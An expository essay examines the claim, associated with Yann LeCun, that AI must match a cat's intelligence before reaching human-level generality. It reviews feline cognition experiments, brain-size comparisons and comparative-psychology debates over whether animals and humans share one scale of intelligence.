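# Whether AI Must Reach Animal-Level Intelligence Before Human-Level Generality

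## The claim that AI is not yet as smart as a cat

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers hold that machines must match the intelligence of an ordinary animal, such as a cat or a rat, before they can match a person's. Since machines have not yet matched a cat, they conclude that human-level AI is a long way off. The most prominent of these researchers is Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. He made the point again online on 4 July 2026. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, had remarked that current systems beat most people at most problems solvable on paper, and LeCun replied that no robot is nearly as smart as a house cat.

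A reader could accept both remarks, because Wilson was talking about work that a person can do at a desk and LeCun about machines with bodies. The dispute is over what the comparison with a cat shows. A machine that fails at a cat's tasks may lack something that every general intelligence needs, in which case its success at desk work will eventually reach a limit. Or the comparison may show little about anything other than robots.

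### What LeCun has said about cats and dogs

LeCun was already making the comparison in 2023. At the Viva Tech conference in Paris that year, he said that an AI system could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in ten minutes, Citi Newsroom reported. He concluded that researchers were missing "something really big" needed to reach even a dog's intelligence. That December, at the tenth anniversary of Meta's AI research lab, he said society would probably get "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI years before human-level AI, according to OODA Loop's summary of a CNBC report. PetaPixel's *Text-Based AI Won't Result in Human-Like Intelligence, Meta Exec Says* (2023) reported the same remarks on 4 December.

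In 2024 LeCun began using the comparison with cats to argue against worries about AI safety. In *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little, all much better than the largest language models. In May a researcher who was leaving OpenAI wrote about the need to learn to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that the field should first have "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* took the quotation from the Wall Street Journal. In October he told an audience at Columbia University that existing systems understand the world less well than a house cat does (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

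LeCun's position has stayed much the same since then. On The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), he argued that the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, and that getting from there to human level is easier. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. He said there that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said that no machine does what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can do, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

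LeCun's criticisms of AI have changed somewhat, though. In December 2023, one of his examples concerned logic. He said a system trained on text does not grasp that if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A. By October 2026, he made an exception for mathematics and software. He said in Seoul that outside those two fields, AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated, and that it still does not understand the real world well enough (reported in Korean in 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His criticism that AI lacks an understanding of the physical world, which the cat comparison illustrates, has stayed more or less the same over these three years.

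### How a language model learns

Most of these remarks are about language models, neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. Developers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and uses billions of adjustable numbers to calculate a probability for each possible next token. This is feasible because the list of possible tokens is finite, as LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with James Manyika of Google that covers the whole procedure (LeCun and Manyika 2026). The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any passage.

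A further stage of training makes the model useful. The model produces many answers, and people rate them. If an answer is a computer program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it instead. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers again to make the better answers more likely.

Learning to predict the next word doesn't require a body. Many current models also learn from images, but a "text-only" model is trained without images, sound or action. At Columbia, LeCun called next-word prediction "kind of a hack". He wants to build systems around a world model instead, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions.

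### What the terms mean

Sensorimotor competence is the ability to perceive surroundings, move through them, grasp objects and adjust to what happens. Animal-level intelligence means the flexible physical and practical competence of a mammal such as a cat or rat, whether in a real or simulated body. Human-level generality is the ability to do, or quickly learn, the full range of tasks that people can do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever abilities it lacks.

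The case for the cat claim depends a good deal on whether "the full range of tasks" includes physical ones. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun includes them by describing human-level AI as having all the capabilities of humans. Others leave them out. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, reviews the definitions in circulation and notes that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, asks only for "cognitive" tasks, which seems to exclude things like locomotion. If physical tasks count, a machine that cannot cross a cluttered room or handle unfamiliar objects falls short of human-level generality by definition, because people can do those things. Much of the cat claim is then true without any argument. If physical tasks do not count, the claim is about how minds work, and it could be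 false.

The distinction between order and dependency also matters throughout the debate. Order is which ability came first. Dependency means that the later ability cannot exist, or that nobody can build it, without the earlier one. For example, people rode horses and smelted iron before they built railways, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that railways need iron and not horses.

### Three versions of the claim

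People who say AI is not yet as smart as a cat may mean any of three things, and LeCun's own statements support some of these meanings more than others.

The comparison can be read as a diagnosis. On this reading, a machine that passes the bar exam but fails at a cat's tasks must lack something that general intelligence requires in any creature. LeCun's Viva Tech remarks fit this reading best. He said that "until we can do this" there would be neither human-level nor cat-level intelligence. In the fuller extract carried by Lifeboat Foundation, "this" is something a baby does. A five-month-old who sees an object floating in the air thinks little of it, but a nine-month-old is surprised, having learned that objects should not float. LeCun said that nobody knew how to give machines this capacity. He mentions cats and people together, as creatures that share something machines lack, though the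 quote on its own sounds like a demand that engineers build cat-level intelligence first.

A system might fail to load a dishwasher because it does not understand objects, because its robot hand is poor, or because it has had little practice. Only the first cause would bear on general intelligence, so it could be a mistake to blame the failure on a lack of intelligence.

The sequence version is a forecast that cat-level AI will arrive first and human-level AI some years later, as LeCun said in December 2023. It could come true simply because cat-level AI is easier to build, with no deeper connection between the two. It could also fail even if the diagnosis of a missing ingredient is correct. If researchers find that ingredient and add it to a system that already handles law, medicine and mathematics, the system might go from below cat level to human level without a catlike period in between.

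The necessity version of the claim is that nothing can be generally intelligent without animal-level intelligence. LeCun comes close to this in his conversation with Manyika, where he says that any intelligent system must be able to represent reality in a way that allows it to make predictions, possibly including predictions about the effects of its own actions. This means the system must have a world model, but it doesn't need a cat's balance, reflexes or ability to pounce.

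Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a manifesto by 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, including LeCun. They argue that the basic ingredients of intelligence (adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from few observations) are found in sensorimotor circuits that have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Following the roboticist Hans Moravec, they hold that abstract thought works only because this older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. They infer that most of the work lies in matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". They propose working up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. At each stage, an artificial animal, robotic or simulated, would have to behave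 so much like the living one that an observer could not tell them apart. They call this sequence "one natural approach" and so do not claim that it is the only possible one.

### The argument step by step

The full argument starts from the claim that AI is not yet as smart as a cat and concludes that human-level generality is far off. It has four premises, and no single author sets it out in quite this form.

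1. Animals and humans share one scale of intelligence, and the cat stands below the human on it.
2. Evolution produced perception and movement long before language and abstract thought, and this order shows that the later abilities depend on the earlier ones.
3. Current AI systems lack the early abilities.
4. Engineers cannot skip the early abilities.
5. Therefore human-level generality is far off, and so is any transformation of the world by AI.

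The three versions draw on these premises differently.

| Premise | Diagnostic version | Sequence version | Necessity version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Evolution's order shows dependency | Helpful | Not needed | Main support |
| Current systems lack the early abilities | Needed | Needed | Needed only for the conclusion about timing |
| Engineers cannot skip them | Needed for the missing ingredient only | Not needed | This is the version itself |

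The bottom right cell of the table matters most. The premise that engineers cannot skip the early abilities restates the necessity version, so it cannot also be a reason for it. The argument has to get its reason elsewhere, and it turns to evolution. But even a real dependency in animals would not show that engineers need the early abilities too, because evolution has to work with the body and brain that a species already has, while engineers can start wherever they like.

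The idea of a single scale of intelligence is hard to reconcile with LeCun's other views. He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, and he points out that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues add that many animals do things that people cannot do well, such as finding their way by echo. If minds are specialised in different ways, it is unclear what "smarter than a cat" means for tasks that cats don't do. LeCun could answer by limiting the comparison to particular abilities, since he told Manyika that current systems fall short of animals "at least" in understanding the physical world and in planning. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) defends him in a similar way, granting that the ranking depends on how one defines intelligence but insisting that cats have a common sense that AI lacks.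 Narrowing the claim in this way makes it easier to defend, but extending it to law or mathematics then requires a further argument.

The way people rank AI against animals and humans can easily change. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) complained that neural networks had mastered only tasks that barely rise to the abilities of many animals, such as recognising speech, and so did not deserve the label "human-level". One reader objected that no animal can play Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo had recently beaten the world's best players. The paper replied that AlphaGo combined several older techniques and was not simply a neural network. Nine years later, the usual complaint is closer to the reverse, that machines lack animal abilities despite their human accomplishments.

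The conclusion that human-level AI is far off also requires an assumption missing from the premises, that reaching animal-level intelligence will take a long time. Estimates of that time vary widely. *From ADP to the Brain* (2014) made replicating the general intelligence of a mouse the grand challenge for this century and perhaps the next, while LeCun speaks of a few conceptual breakthroughs. If Zador and colleagues are right that the step from animal to human intelligence is small, nearly all the remaining work lies in reaching a cat's level. A sudden advance in robotics would then quickly bring human-level AI close, even though the argument is used to urge patience.

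The other is a link between how general AI is and how much it changes society, and LeCun has co-written papers that lean in different directions on this. Zador and colleagues expect AI to change society as profoundly as computers did, but say it must first become more human-like in its capabilities. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI need not be general to be "groundbreaking and powerful", since people are specialised and still very useful. LeCun also told the audience at Brown that he sees huge potential for AI in materials science and catalysis. None of this amounts to a second industrial revolution, but the argument in Goldfeder and colleagues' paper gives reason to doubt the inference from "dumber than a cat" to "no great change for decades".

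## What cats can do and what cat-level AI would mean

LeCun describes the cat as an animal that remembers, understands the physical world and plans complex actions. Psychologists have tested cats on all three. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* (McGrath, Horschler and Hancock, 2024), written by employees of a pet-food company, acknowledges that research on cats' minds lags well behind research on dogs'. Cats do well on some of these tests and surprisingly badly on others. The tests mostly don't measure the things that most impress people about cats, such as jumping and hunting.

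### Memory and hidden objects

Cats can remember a single meal. In *Use of incidentally encoded memory from a single experience in cats*, Takagi, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2017) led cats to four open containers of food and let them eat from two. They then swapped all the containers for empty ones, so the smell of leftovers could not guide the cats, and unexpectedly brought them back fifteen minutes later. The cats spent longer exploring the containers they had not eaten from. AAHA's *Cats may have episodic memory like people, dogs* (2017) reports that in a second version, the cats also went first to the one baited container they had left uneaten, and did so more often than chance would predict.

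Cats are worse at remembering where something has just gone. Live Science's *How much do cats and dogs remember?* describes a 2006 experiment in which 24 cats watched a person hide an object in one of four boxes and then waited for up to a minute. Most began to have trouble finding it after 30 seconds. Cats seem to remember longer when the memory guides their own legs. Researchers stopped cats mid-walk when only their front legs had stepped over an obstacle, and then lowered the obstacle out of the way. When the cats set off again, they still lifted their hind legs over the place where it had been, in one case after ten minutes.

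Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided its development in infants into six stages. At the fifth, a child who watches a toy move from one hiding place to another can find it. At the sixth, which children reach between 18 and 24 months, the child can also find a toy that someone moved while it was hidden, for example inside a container.

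Most experiments put cats at the fifth stage of object permanence. In 1986 François Doré found that adult cats could follow an object through moves they saw but not through moves they didn't see. They looked where they had last seen it disappear, or under the nearest cover. Goulet and colleagues (1994) got a similar result in *Object Permanence and Working-Memory in Cats*. When they carried an object behind a container and secretly transferred it to the back of a screen, the cats searched at or near the container. Gruber, Girgus and Banuazizi had earlier found the same limit in kittens, in *The development of object permanence in the cat*. Kittens raised in houses advanced faster than those raised in cages, but both groups failed when the moves were hidden.

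Another psychologist, Claude Dumas, suspected that the tests were too unlike hunting. Dumas designed one that resembled a chase and concluded that cats could find a secretly moved object after all. Critics replied that the cats might simply have learned which place led to a reward.

The newest of these studies suggests that motivation strongly affects how well cats perform. Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025), in *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, visited 18 cats at home and hid a toy in one of two cardboard boxes while the cat watched. The cats found the toy in only 16 of 36 trials, a poor score on a test that cats usually pass. But in 15 trials the cat never went near the boxes. In the 21 trials where it searched, it looked in the correct box first 15 times.

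Forman and colleagues also made the toy reappear from the wrong box. Infants and dogs tend to look longer at an event like this and to explore the object more. The cats instead played more with the toy when it came out of the box where they had seen it hidden. Forman and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected the cats' understanding or their mood.

### Sounds, strings and routes

Cats do better when they can use their ears. Takagi, Arahori and colleagues (2016), in *There's no ball without noise*, tested whether cats expect a rattling box to contain something. In the set-up, described in Why Evolution Is True's *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016), thirty cats watched an experimenter shake a box of metal balls and then turn it over. Most of the cats lived in Japanese cat cafés and were used to strangers. An electromagnet could hold the balls still during the shaking,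 so the box made no noise, or hold them in place afterwards, so nothing fell out. Two of the four combinations were physically odd: a rattling box that dropped nothing and a silent box that dropped balls.

Overall, the cats looked longer at the odd combinations. Takagi and colleagues concluded that cats have a causal understanding of noise, and suggested that it helps them hunt. Cats often wait for prey where they can't see well (*Cats seem to grasp the laws*, 2016). *Why Evolution Is True* questioned the conclusion because, after a rattle, the cats looked about equally long whether or not any balls fell out, though only the empty result should have surprised them. A learned association between rattling and objects would account for much of the result, without any grasp of gravity.

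A later experiment is harder to explain this way. In *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues (2021) left each of 50 cats alone in a familiar room and played its owner's voice five times from a loudspeaker outside. After another 2.5 seconds, the owner's voice or a stranger's came from either the same loudspeaker or one inside the room, at least four metres away. Eight people then watched videos of the cats with the voices masked and rated how surprised each cat looked. The cats looked most surprised when the owner's voice came from inside the room, as if the owner had suddenly moved there, and less surprised when a stranger's voice did.

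This suggests that a cat tracks where its unseen owner is. But the effect did not appear with other cats' meows or electronic sounds, and it showed up in the ratings but not in how quickly the cats turned to look. Takagi and colleagues also could not tell whether the cats were surprised to hear the owner in the new place or to find the owner missing from the old one.

Cats have done poorly when they had to choose between strings. In 2009 the psychologist Britta Osthaus and two students tied treats to strings and put them under a plastic screen, where 15 cats could see the food but not reach it (Los Angeles Times, 2009). With one string, every cat learned to pull it to get the treat. When two strings lay side by side and only one led to food, none of the cats consistently chose the right one. With two crossed strings, one cat chose wrongly every time and the rest did no better than chance.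 Scientific American's *What's going on in your cat's head* points out that cats may just enjoy pulling string, in which case the test is weak evidence of what they understand. But Forman and colleagues saw something similar while preparing their study. They placed a transparent barrier about a metre wide between the cats and the boxes, and the cats walked straight up to it, sat down and did not look for a way round.

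The evidence that cats plan complex actions is the thinnest. Dorais Pagé and Dumas tested something much simpler in *Strategy planning in cats (Felis catus) in a progressive elimination task* (2003). Their cats had to empty three baited bowls, returning to the starting point after each visit. The cats organised their search by distance, and a bowl's distance from the start mattered most in their first choice. This is an efficient way to collect food, but an animal could do it by going to the nearest bowl it remembers as full, without planning the whole route.

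### What the tests miss

A cat jumping onto a high shelf has to judge the distance and push off with the right force, because it has little chance to correct a mistake in the air. It can do this with shelves it has never seen before. Hunting is harder, because the target moves and tries to escape. McGrath and colleagues report that feral cats live mainly on small mammals such as mice, rats and rabbits, and also catch birds, frogs and insects. A cat that regularly catches prey that runs or flies out of sight must be good at guessing where the prey will reappear, even if the cat fails tests in which a psychologist moves a toy behind a screen.

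Cats also take care over details that don't seem to matter. Atlas of Science's *How do cats avoid small obstacles during walking?* describes four cats walking repeatedly along a narrow corridor with harmless round objects, each a centimetre high, on the floor. The cats consistently avoided stepping on them.

The way a cat handles a strange room may be the ability closest to what LeCun has in mind. Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, observe that a cat entering a new space knows at once which surfaces it can walk on, where it can hide and what it can knock to the floor. This is an everyday observation, not an experimental result. They argue that it shows real generalisation, beyond what simple association could produce, but still falls short of human reasoning. To use a shelf, a cat only has to recognise one property of it, that it can be walked on. Judging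 whether one object will fit inside another requires representing a relation between two things, either of which could be anything. Hummel and Heaton think the ability to represent such relations is one of the things that separate human thought from that of most animals.

Their distinction may help explain why cats are so much better at moving around a room than at choosing between crossed strings. A jump depends on where the shelf is relative to the cat's own body, whereas the string task depends on how each string is related to the food. If so, "understanding the physical world" covers at least two abilities, and cats are excellent only at relating objects to their own bodies.

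### The size of a cat's brain

LeCun has also compared cats with language models by size. He said in *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons and about 2,000 synapses, or connections, per neuron, which makes 1.6 trillion synapses. He treats each synapse as the equivalent of a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a language model. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, had 175 billion parameters, about a ninth of the cat's total. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all, slightly more than the cat's total.

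These figures are rough. In 2017, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and other neuroscientists found about 250 million neurons in a cat's cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. IBM researchers had earlier assumed that the cortex had about 760 million neurons and six trillion synapses. A synapse is also not much like a parameter, because it is a living connection that changes throughout the cat's life, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends.

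Even if the numbers were exact, we could not infer much about ability from them. LeCun considered the largest models of 2024 less capable than a cat, though he estimated that they were about the same size as a cat's brain. GPT-3.5, at a ninth of that size, could write a passable essay. Ability seems to depend at least as much on what a network has learned, and what it learned from, as on how many connections it has.

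In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced that it had simulated a network on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons and nearly nine trillion synapses. The simulation ran on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, hundreds of times slower than a real brain. Henry Markram, who led a rival brain simulation project in Switzerland, wrote an angry open letter calling the announcement a hoax. He objected that IBM had reduced each neuron to a single point, leaving out its branches and most of its chemistry, and that connecting a great many such points does not make a cat's brain. Modha's team had claimed only to match the scale of a cat's cortex. Their network had more simulated neurons and synapses than they thought a cat's cortex contained, but it could not produce a cat's behaviour, such as hunting.

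### Four meanings of "cat-level"

If size does not determine whether a machine has reached cat level, we need a test of ability. The choice of test depends on what people mean by "cat level", a phrase they use in at least four ways.

People who compare AI to cats often mean bodily skill. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun asking, "Where is a robot that's as good as a cat in the physical world?" Researchers could test whether one exists by releasing robots and cats in unfamiliar furnished houses and comparing how well they cross the rooms, climb the shelves and catch a moving lure. If a robot did badly, running its controller in a good simulated body would help show whether the fault lay in the software or in weak motors and clumsy paws.

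Others have speed of learning in mind. To test this, researchers would give an adult cat and an already trained machine the same unfamiliar problem, such as a new kind of latch, and count how many attempts each needs. They would count attempts on a new problem because comparisons of total experience depend heavily on the unit. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, Brodsky reports LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old child has been awake for only 16,000 hours but has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. The child therefore appears to learn far faster when experience is measured in hours rather than bytes.

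Physical prediction is the ability to foresee what objects will do, including objects out of sight. A machine could show this without a body by watching scenes and predicting what happens next. Cats would need to be tested on the same scenes, because otherwise researchers might base the standard on what people imagine a cat understands. In the crossed-strings test, a machine that chose at random would match most of the cats. A fair comparison would therefore include things cats are good at predicting, such as where an escaping animal will reappear.

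The last meaning is autonomy. A feral cat finds its own food, avoids danger and decides what to do without anyone giving it a task. The equivalent test for a robot would be to leave it in an unfamiliar neighbourhood for a month, with no instructions and no guaranteed electricity, and record how often a person had to rescue it.

A machine could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. LeCun's theory is mainly about physical prediction, since he thinks intelligence requires a world model. His favourite evidence, the lack of household robots, is mainly about bodily skill. A robot that could chase a mouse across an unfamiliar kitchen would answer his question about robots, but it might rely on fast reflexes and predict very little. A system that predicted physical events better than any cat would come closer to what his theory requires, even if it had no body.

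## Whether animals and humans lie on a single scale of intelligence

The forecast that AI will reach cat-level intelligence before human-level intelligence relies on a single scale, with AI currently below cats and cats below people. Intelligence on this scale is like height, in that every creature has some amount of it and anything that grows must pass through the heights in between. If cats and people are instead good at different things, a machine could come to match people in many respects without ever having been at the level of a cat.

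### The ladder of nature

The idea of a scale is much older than psychology. Aristotle ranked living things from lower to higher, in what later writers called the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. According to *Early comparative psychology*, psychologists from Darwin's day until about the 1930s assumed a similar "phylogenetic scale" from the dullest animals to the brightest. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who had compared fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on learning tasks, still wrote about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

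William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued against the idea of a single scale in 1969. Their objection, as Macphail explains it in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), was that Darwin had replaced the scale with a tree. All living species sit at the tips of its branches, so none is higher or lower than another, and comparing a few distant relatives does not reveal how intelligence evolved. Dewey (2007) applies the point to the series rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, although the series suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat. Cats and people share an ancestor that lived roughly 90 million years ago, and both lineages have been changing since.

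This refutes the ladder as an account of ancestry, but we can still rank living animals, just as we can rank rats, cats and people by weight although none of them descends from the others. LeCun could therefore accept everything Hodos and Campbell said about ancestry and still hold that people are smarter than cats. He would need some other reason to think that cat-level intelligence is a stage on the way to human-level intelligence.

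Some psychologists tried to replace the ladder with "grades", which are groups of species at a similar level of organisation, whether or not they are close relatives. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defends grades and cites the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who agreed that the usual series from fish to man is not a line of descent but still thought the comparison valid and valuable. Greenberg also points out that toxicity tests on rodents give useful warnings about people, despite the distant relationship. He would rank species by how flexibly they behave or by their complexity, which biologists have measured by counting the types of component in an organism.

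The toxicity example shows that rodents and people share a good deal of chemistry, but they could share it without either being higher than the other. Greenberg also concedes that the criteria for grades are subjective, so another researcher could choose different ones and get a different order. Macphail, whose condition is more demanding, argues that we could speak of stages if intelligence evolved in every lineage by adding the same devices in the same order, each depending on the ones before. If two species became intelligent by different routes, one might solve more problems than the other, but we could not infer from the less successful species what the other's ancestors were like.

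### Rankings that fell apart

Psychologists who tried to rank species by experiment ran into more practical problems. Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, describes an attempt by Harold Fink, published in 1954. Fink put pigs, dogs, cats, chicks, rats, turtles and other animals through a maze with four alleys. An animal had to find the food in one alley ten times in a row before Fink moved the food to the next alley. Fifty blindfolded college students traced a version of the maze with a finger. The students did best, and cats came second from last, below chicks, rats and the eastern painted turtle.

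Hardly anyone would conclude from Fink's results that turtles are smarter than cats. Fink tried to make the comparison fair by allowing turtles 30 minutes per trial and dogs only 1.3, but slow animals then waited longer between choosing an alley and finding the food, which makes the connection harder to learn. The animals also differed in age, in their senses and in how much they wanted the food. Every species eventually solved the maze. Thomas concludes that researchers should compare the intelligence of species by which tasks each can learn at all, under conditions that suit it, rather than by counting trials or errors.

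Even that approach has produced differences that later disappeared. In a reversal task, an animal learns to choose A over B. The experimenter then switches the reward to B, and then back to A, perhaps 20 times. Bitterman reported that monkeys, rats and pigeons got quicker with each switch and that fish did not. By 1975, fish and reptiles had shown some improvement too.

In 1982 Euan Macphail surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated any difference in intelligence, of kind or degree, among non-human species. He proposed the null hypothesis that no such differences exist. On this view, a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and people are more intelligent than both because only people have an inborn device for acquiring language.

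Macphail's reasoning depends on "contextual variables", such as hunger, eyesight and hands, which affect performance without being part of intelligence. For example, rats running for 256 food pellets slow down sharply when the reward drops to 16, and become slower than rats that have only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four did not slow down. Bitterman took this to mean that fish form no expectations. But rats in a runway also do not react this way when the reward is sugar water, and Bitterman later found that goldfish can form the kind of association he had said they could not.

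The weakness of the null hypothesis is that it is very hard to refute, since a sceptic can nearly always suggest one more contextual variable. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a 2020 review, sides with critics who replied that nobody can say whether species differ in intelligence without an agreed definition of it, and recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities instead. Still, if Macphail was even roughly right, there are no levels of intelligence between a fish and a cat, and building artificial worms, fish, rodents and primates in turn would yield better bodies and senses without much gain in general intelligence. The difference between people and cats would be language, which is what current AI does best. This doesn't make a language model equal to a person, because Macphail thought that people add language to a capacity for learning that all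 vertebrates share.

### Comparing many species at once

The case for a common scale would be stronger if the same species consistently did best across large numbers of animals and tasks. The best-known attempt at a broad comparison, *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean et al., 2014), reports two tests given to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it, and failed if it went back to the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food out through the side of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall. Across species, brain size predicted success better than any other factor measured, including social group size.

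The pattern looks weaker on closer inspection. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyses the first test and finds that only the anthropoid primates, the group that includes monkeys and apes, did better than the one-in-three success rate expected by chance. The link between brain size and performance also held within that group but not among the other mammals. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out that the sample contained few birds. A later study, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, reports that these birds matched apes despite having much smaller brains. Holding back from an obvious but useless movement is also only one ability, and a species could be excellent at it and poor at most other things.

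In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues covered more tasks but a narrower range of animals, pooling published results from nine kinds of experiment on non-human primates, including reversal learning, tool use and finding hidden objects. Genera that did well in one kind of experiment tended to do well in the others, with the great apes generally at the top, and a single score for each genus captured much of the pattern. The following year, they found that absolute brain size predicted this score better than brain size relative to the body. Because primates have fairly similar eyes and hands, Macphail's contextual variables are less of a concern here than in a comparison between cats and turtles. The results are good evidence for something like a scale among primates, but they don't show where a cat would fall on it, or whether a cat would fit on it at all.

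### General intelligence within a species

Another line of research looks for general intelligence in the differences between individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called *g*. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, reports that *g* explains about 40% of the variation in people's performance, and that animal studies have found a similar factor explaining between 30% and 60%. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the animal evidence in 2017 and argued that general intelligence is not unique to humans. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since reported similar evidence for pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

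These percentages are less impressive than they sound. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) reexamined 555 correlations between pairs of tests and found an average of only 0.185. At that level, an animal's result on one test accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. Yet correlations this low can still produce a general factor that looks substantial. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the leading factor explains (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* of the total variation. With five tests and *r* = 0.185, that is about 35%. With five unrelated tests it would be 20%, and random variation in a small sample would push it higher.

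Even a strong *g* within a species would not show that different species lie on a single scale. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* stresses that *g* describes a population and does not measure how general any one individual is. If cats that are quick to open latches were also quick to find hidden toys, we would learn something about how cats differ from one another, but not whether a cat has less of the same ability that a person has.

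### More capacity or a different kind of mind

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that people differ from other primates mainly in having greater information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. On this account, language, tool-making and reasoning about other minds all follow from this one increase rather than from a separate adaptation for each.

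Much of the evidence concerns how quickly animals and humans learn. In one task, an animal must find food under the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds 96. The gap in memory for sequences is just as wide. Rats took thousands of trials to distinguish two three-item sequences better than chance, whereas people were almost perfect after ten.

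Cantlon and Piantadosi explain how a difference in amount could become a difference in kind. Someone who can hold only three items in mind will never notice the repetition in ABAB, because AB and ABA contain no repeated pair. Someone who can hold four can spot the rule and extend it indefinitely. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts. Similarly, in computer science, a machine with too little memory can recognise only the simplest patterns of symbols, but a modest increase lets it handle nested structures like those in human sentences.

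The theory makes few assumptions, but its evidence consists largely of the trial counts that Thomas warned against. A cat that fails to find the odd wooden block may be unable to grasp the rule, or it may care less about the food or pay little attention to blocks. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that instruction also speeds up children's learning. They say that species specialise in ways that rule out a single definition of intelligence across them, and they do not claim that all animals lie on one scale. As an example, they mention that bats, possums and primates differ sharply in the parts of the brain that handle sensation and movement. Their common quantity could explain why people outdo chimpanzees at so many things without providing a clear way to rank a bat against a cat.

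Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli had argued for a much sharper break between animal and human minds in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They held that animals respond to relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but only people reason about the roles things play in a relation regardless of how those things look. A person sees at once that a doghouse is to a dog as a birdhouse is to a bird, even though the two houses look nothing alike. Pigeons and baboons can learn to sort displays into "all the same" and "all different", but Penn and colleagues argued that they could be reacting to how varied a display looks rather than grasping the abstract relation. As evidence, they noted that the animals do worse when a display contains few items and so has less variety to detect.

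Cantlon and Piantadosi answer with cases in which animals compare one relation with another. Chimpanzees can do this after training with symbols for "same" and "different", and crows have done so with colours, shapes and sizes. Children under five often fail. Penn and colleagues could still reply that matching colours is a perceptual task, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a truly abstract relation. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue for continuity, on the grounds that many other animals have the essential ingredients of human intelligence apart from complex language.

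This disagreement matters more for forecasting AI than whether a cat is more intelligent than a turtle. If people differ from cats mainly in capacity, then a cat-level machine might become human-level with more memory and computing power, and that step could be quick, as Zador and colleagues expect. If Penn and colleagues are right, a machine with all of a cat's abilities would still lack the ability most important for science and mathematics. In that case, engineers might find out how to build that ability before they could match a cat's other abilities, or long after.

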